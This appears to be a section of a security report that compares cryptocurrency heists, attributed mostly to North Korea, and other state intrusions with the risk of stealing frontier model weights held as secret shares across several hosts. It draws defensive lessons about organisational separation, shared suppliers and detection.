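No developer has announced that it runs a frontier model on shares, so there are no known thefts from such a system to study. Cryptocurrency companies are the nearest real test. Many of them set up their systems so that nobody can spend large sums alone, and hackers working for North Korea have attacked them for years. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) counts 100 North Korean thefts since 2017, with $7.4 billion of the total loss in 2026.

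### Several keys or one shared key

Cryptocurrency owners spend their holdings by signing a transaction with a private key, a secret number typically 32 bytes long. Under multi-signature control, each holder has their own complete key, and the blockchain, the public ledger of payments, accepts a transaction once enough holders have signed it. An MPC wallet has only one key. Each holder has a share of it, and they produce a signature together without assembling the key, much as hosts would run a model on shares. The Block's *MPC Wallet* notes that a wallet's policy may also require separate human approval for each share.

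Neither arrangement is quite like split weights, because the thief needs only a valid signature. The system produces signatures every day for its rightful users, so he can succeed without learning any key if he gets the holders to sign the wrong transaction. Getting MPC hosts to answer a question gives a thief only the answer, so to obtain the weights he must steal the shares or get the hosts to run a program that outputs the weights. Thefts of keys are therefore better evidence about the theft of shares, while cases of deceived signers show how hosts might come to approve a harmful program.

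### Ronin: four keys at one company

In March 2022, hackers emptied a bridge belonging to Ronin, the blockchain of the online game Axie Infinity. A bridge holds assets on one blockchain while their owners use substitutes on another. Withdrawals from this bridge needed signatures from five of nine validators, each with its own key. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains that the hackers got all five signatures after deceiving one employee of Sky Mavis, the company behind the game.

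Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and the attacker worked his way from the employee's account to all four. The fifth validator he used belonged to a separate organisation, the Axie DAO. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had asked the DAO for help with heavy traffic, and the DAO had let the company sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March the attacker used it, through a Sky Mavis server, to get the DAO's signature.

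The scheme was supposed to require a thief to compromise five holders, but one break-in and one forgotten permission were enough. Without that permission, a thief who had taken over Sky Mavis's validators would still have needed only one of the other five. A developer who splits weights should therefore count the organisations that control the hosts rather than the hosts, and check whether any organisation can act for another.

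Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the threshold was low because some validators had fallen behind or got stuck while updating their copy of the ledger, so a higher threshold might have interrupted the service. A developer choosing between 2-of-3 and 3-of-3 faces the same trade-off. After the theft, Ronin raised the threshold to eight, which would have required the attacker to capture three of the remaining four validators.

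Ronin blamed the small number of validators and planned to increase it from nine to 21, and eventually to more than 100. Adding validators makes theft harder only if different organisations run them and the threshold rises too.

Both fraudulent withdrawals appeared on a public ledger, but Sky Mavis did not discover them until six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The company had no proper system for tracking large outflows.

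### Harmony: two stolen keys

Three months later, hackers stole about $100 million from Horizon, a bridge run by the blockchain company Harmony. Five validators controlled the bridge, and any two could approve a transaction, according to Halborn's *Explained: The Harmony Horizon Bridge Hack*. The hackers stole two private keys, which makes this the clearest reported case of separate keys being stolen.

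Security Affairs quotes Harmony as saying that it had encrypted each key twice, with a passphrase and with a key management service, and that no machine had access to several keys in readable form. Ducklin (2022), in *Harmony blockchain loses nearly $100M due to hacked private keys*, adds that Harmony stored each key in two parts. The attacker still decrypted a number of them.

Digital Money Box's *Harmony's $100M Hack Was Due to a Compromised Multi-Sig Scheme, Says Analyst* reproduces a simpler explanation from the security chief of Polygon, another blockchain company. He thought the attacker had broken into the servers that signed ordinary transactions and found the keys there in plain text. He was guessing from outside Harmony, but his explanation could be consistent with Harmony's statement if each server held one readable key. A machine that signs automatically has to be able to decrypt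 its key, so encrypting the stored key does not stop someone who controls the machine. The same is true of a machine running an ordinary model, which has to be able to decrypt the weights.

Harmony kept all the keys itself, so one company's defences protected them all. In January 2023, the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft and said the hackers had used a malware campaign named TraderTraitor, as CoinDesk's *FBI: North Korean Hackers Behind $100M Horizon Bridge Theft* (2023) reports. The FBI later used the same name for two much larger thefts.

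### Radiant and Bybit: signers who approved the theft

The attackers who breached Radiant Capital, a lending service, did not need to take the keys. Radiant required three signatures from a pool of eleven people. Behnke (2024) points out in *Explained: The Radiant Capital Hack* that such a pool gives an attacker many possible targets. There are 165 ways to choose three people from eleven, compared with one if the pool has only three.

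The attack began on 11 September 2024, when someone posing as a former contractor sent a PDF containing malware over Telegram, according to The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital*. Over the following weeks, the attackers prepared malicious programs on four blockchains. On 16 October, the signers saw harmless transactions on their screens and approved malicious ones. SecurityWeek quotes Radiant as saying that ordinary checks and simulations revealed no obvious discrepancy. The security company Mandiant attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea.

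OneKey's *One PDF, $50M Gone* (2024) quotes a software developer who said that, to his knowledge, the signers had used different combinations of operating systems, software and hardware wallets (small devices that keep a key off the computer). If he was right, Radiant had much of the diversity that seems useful based on counts of shared software flaws. It did not help because the attackers deceived each signer about what he was signing, and the signers apparently had no independent way to check.

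Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in a hack in February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea but does not describe the method. Investigators hired by Bybit traced the attack to Safe, the supplier of its multi-signature software. The attackers had altered Safe's web interface to show Bybit's signers a routine transfer while they approved a different one. All the signers relied on the same interface, so one change deceived everyone whose approval the attackers needed. OpenZeppelin (2026) notes that the money was in a cold wallet, which companies keep offline for security.

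In a split model, the tool each host uses to review a new program before running it on its shares corresponds to Safe's interface. If one supplier provides that tool to all three hosts, an attacker who controls the supplier can show all of them a harmless program in place of the real one. A host could protect itself by using its own equipment to build the program from source code and compare the result with the program it received, provided its staff can understand what the code does.

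### Binance: giving orders to an MPC wallet

The largest theft is also the closest parallel to stealing split model weights, because the stolen funds were in a wallet that used multi-party computation (MPC), which splits a key among several parties. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea in an alert two days later, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026).

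Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) gives a timeline from the company's preliminary report:

- In June, an employee who wanted to install an AI programming tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance's security systems noticed suspicious activity, but the attackers had already learned which employees were responsible for the wallets.
- In September, the attackers invited a developer to a fake job interview and persuaded him to download a test project. It contained malware that the security software missed.
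- On 20 October, they used his computer and an internal AI tool to reach the machines of two more engineers. They then obtained permission to deploy software inside Binance's infrastructure.
- On 29 October, they gained access to the internal service that signs transactions and used it to send themselves the money.

IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) reports that Binance found no evidence that private keys had leaked. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026), TRM Labs concluded that the exchange's own system had signed for the attackers, partly because nine of the ten blockchains had lost money through ordinary signed transfers. MPC may therefore have kept the key secret as intended, while the attackers controlled the service that sent it signing requests.

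Someone with the same control over a model running on shares could query it as often as they liked, but would not have the weights. The permission to deploy software is more worrying, because if three hosts used a common release system, an outsider with that permission would have the same access as the release engineers in the insider examples.

The timeline also suggests that detecting an intrusion early may not protect the remaining shares. Binance detected one intrusion more than four months before the theft, and the attackers came back by another route. A host that finds an intruder would have to assume that the same operation is continuing at the other hosts, and refresh the shares even if its own machines now look clean.

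MPC also slowed the response. The attackers had used a feature of the Ethereum blockchain to give a program they controlled the right to move funds from a Binance wallet, and suspending withdrawals did not remove that right. Cotidianul's *Clienții Binance nu vor suporta pierderile* summarises Binance's explanation that cancelling the right required a new signature, and that the team had to devise a special procedure because it had no single private key with which to sign immediately. The outflows began at 20:05 UTC, and Binance cancelled the right at 00:10. Stopping a split model should be easier, since under 3-of-3 any host can halt it alone, but an emergency repair that needs every host's cooperation could be delayed in the same way.

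### The cases compared

| Case | Approval needed | What the attacker controlled | Route | Approximate loss | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 validators | 4 validators at one company and the signature of a fifth | One deceived employee, then an old permission | 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, or about $620 million | FBI |
| Harmony, 2022 | 2 of 5 validators | At least 2 keys | Keys that one company stored | $100 million | FBI |
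| Radiant, 2024 | 3 of 11 signers | What the signers saw | Malware in a PDF | $50 million | Mandiant |
| Bybit, 2025 | Several signers | What the signers saw | One supplier's interface | $1.5 billion | FBI |
| Binance, 2026 | MPC wallet with no single key | The signing service | Several engineers' computers | $6.3 billion | FBI |

The attackers took over the keys at Harmony and the keys for four of the five signatures at Ronin. At Radiant and Bybit, they deceived the signers without taking their keys, and at Binance they sent instructions to the signing system. Most of these thefts look like common-cause events, because one operation produced all the approvals the thief needed.

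None of the accounts describes an attacker who broke separately into several well-defended organisations with nothing in common. Such an attack may be too hard, or it may never have been necessary. Ronin's five signers belonged to two organisations, but one could sign for the other. Harmony kept every key itself. The cases are therefore strong evidence that a badly separated split fails, but they hardly test a split between hosts with separate owners, staff and software. They also suggest that such separation is rare, even when billions of dollars depend on it.

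Other thefts in 2026 fit the same pattern, as far as the available details show. In April, KelpDAO, an investment service, lost about $290 million after attackers compromised two servers. One outside company, LayerZero, hosted both, according to *North Korean hackers suspected of $382m crypto heist* (The Straits Times, 2026). In September, the exchange Bitget lost $351.6 million from its hot wallets, which stay online to pay out withdrawals, according to *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget* (Reddy, 2026). Like a hot wallet, a model that answers users all day has to stay online, whereas an idle encrypted backup can be kept offline like a cold wallet.

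Large thefts tend to come through a company's machines and staff. CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026) cites TRM Labs' count of 207 attacks in the first half of the year, with total losses of $972 million. Compromises of infrastructure and operations made up about 15% of the attacks but 76% of the losses. They averaged roughly $24 million each, compared with $1.3 million for the other attacks. Even mathematically perfect secret sharing can leave a company open to such compromises.

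### Thefts from a single holder

In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 stole email from Microsoft's cloud by forging login tokens with one stolen signing key. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel with members from industry, linked the group to China in its 2024 review. The group entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including senior US officials.

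The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business accounts too. Microsoft had planned to retire it in 2021 but had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage, and it had no alarm for keys that were too old. The US State Department, a customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Microsoft could not establish how or when the group had obtained the key. The Board judged the intrusion preventable.

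The case shows that a very large company can lose one of its most sensitive secrets and not know how. This may not hold for a facility built to RAND's SL5, because the key worked inside an internet-connected service and the Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

Splitting the key might have changed the outcome. With the whole key, Storm-0558 could forge tokens on its own machines, where Microsoft could not see it. If independent hosts had each held only a share of the key, the group would have had to capture enough shares or keep sending requests to the signing system, as the Binance attackers did. Those requests would have left traces and stopped working once Microsoft shut the group out. Similarly, an attacker who has a whole model can run it out of the developer's sight, but one who can only query it leaves traces and can be shut out.

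Microsoft could also have made the stolen key worthless by replacing it on time, which a developer cannot do with copied weights.

A single device can also be weak from the day it is set up. The Block describes a firmware flaw in certain Coldcard hardware wallets that let attackers regenerate owners' secret recovery phrases without touching the devices. Losses were as much as $130 million, and many owners had followed recommended practice.

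The same fault would be dangerous in a split design, because secret sharing depends on random numbers. In the earlier example, the dealer drew the shares 17 and 88 at random and calculated the third, 37. A thief who could predict the random numbers would need to steal only the 37, so three hosts with separate owners and software would protect the weights no better than the host that holds that share. If the thief has not yet taken anything, the hosts can repair this after delivery by refreshing the shares with random numbers from their own generators.

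### What the next victim costs

Two Chinese campaigns, Cloud Hopper and Salt Typhoon, suggest that a state can sometimes reuse much of its work on one victim when it attacks the next.

In the Cloud Hopper campaign, hackers broke into managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies. A 2018 US indictment linked the hackers to China's Ministry of State Security and described how they used one provider's access to reach clients in at least 12 countries. After the first break-in, reaching each additional client of the same provider presumably took much less effort. Three hosts that outsource their administration to one provider would be exposed in the same way, even if they had separate owners and were on different continents.

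By the end of 2024, the White House had counted nine US telephone and internet companies breached by the hacking group Salt Typhoon. In August 2025, US and allied agencies reported that the hackers had been very successful at exploiting publicly known flaws in network equipment, and that the agencies had not seen them use zero-days. The hackers also moved between networks through connections that the companies trusted. An attacker who can breach many networks through published flaws needs to put little effort into finding new ones, though a host that is patched promptly and has no trusted link to the others would be harder to breach.

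The number of victims doesn't show how likely a thief is to breach three particular hosts. A spy who wants access to telephone networks in general can try many companies and use whichever ones he gets into. If he tried 90 and got into nine, each company had a 10% risk on average, and a thief who needed three specific companies would probably have failed. Nobody outside the operation knows how many attempts failed.

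Preparation can carry over between victims as well. Before the Binance theft, the attackers tested their code on two wallets and rehearsed the final version on another. Crypto Valley Journal reports that TRM Labs saw the same practice in the Bybit and KelpDAO attacks. The FBI used the name TraderTraitor for both the Bybit and Binance thefts, although IBTimes UK cautions that this doesn't prove the same people were responsible. If they were, they could use their experience from one target on the next, and a state that had breached one host would learn things about the MPC software that apply to all the hosts.

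### Signal's split recovery keys

Some split secrets have not been stolen, as far as is publicly known. The messaging service Signal has to let users recover encrypted data after losing a phone, without being able to read the data itself. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (2024), by Signal engineers and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a system for this. It spreads the information needed to recover a key over three kinds of protected hardware at three cloud companies, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's chip should not expose the keys.

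The hosts here differ in both owner and hardware, which is much closer to the separation a split model would need than anything at Ronin or Harmony. Splitting a small secret can also be cheap. The paper put the cost at a quarter of a cent per user per year and the time for a recovery at about a third of a second.

However, the lack of a known theft is weak evidence of security. When the paper appeared, only part of the system was in use, though by millions of people, so the full three-way split had no long record of resisting attack. A state that wants one person's messages can also attack that person's phone, which is usually easier than breaching three cloud companies. And if a thief copied the recovery keys, the theft might go unnoticed because no money would be missing.

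### Why the record gives no failure rate

Victims report successful attacks far more often than failed ones, and all 100 incidents in TRM Labs' count are thefts. Calculating how often threshold systems fail requires knowing how many exist and how many attacks they have repelled. If five thefts came from 50 comparable systems, the failure rate would be 10%, but if they came from 5,000, it would be 0.1%. The same problem applies to single hosts, so reported breaches can't be used to rank the two designs.

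Cryptocurrency theft is also unusually visible, because the money disappears from a public ledger and customers complain. By contrast, Microsoft still had its key after Storm-0558 copied it, and a developer would still have its weights after a theft. Successful thefts of weights may therefore be missing from the record, as are most of the state attacks that RAND's experts knew of. Thefts of single shares that led to nothing further may be missing too.

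Much of the evidence comes from the victims, who have reasons to present the attacker as exceptionally capable. The head of Bitget was the source for its suspicion of North Korea, and LayerZero, whose servers the KelpDAO attackers had used, named a North Korean group on what it called preliminary indications. An FBI statement carries more weight but need not include proof. Cotidianul reports that after the FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, President Trump said nobody knew for certain who was responsible. These doubts matter for judging what a top-priority state operation can do. They have little effect on the technical lesson, since a forgotten permission is just as dangerous whoever finds it.

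North Korea also wants money, which victims can sometimes recover. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss. Nobody can freeze a copied model, so stolen weights are worth more to the thief than these cases suggest, and a state might put more effort into stealing them.

A limit on outgoing data can hardly protect a private key, which fits into a single short message. It can do more to protect a frontier model, which fills terabytes. But the Binance attackers apparently had access to a developer's computer for at least 29 days before the theft. In that time, an attacker could copy 2.5 terabytes under the looser cap in the earlier examples, though only 25 gigabytes under the tighter one.
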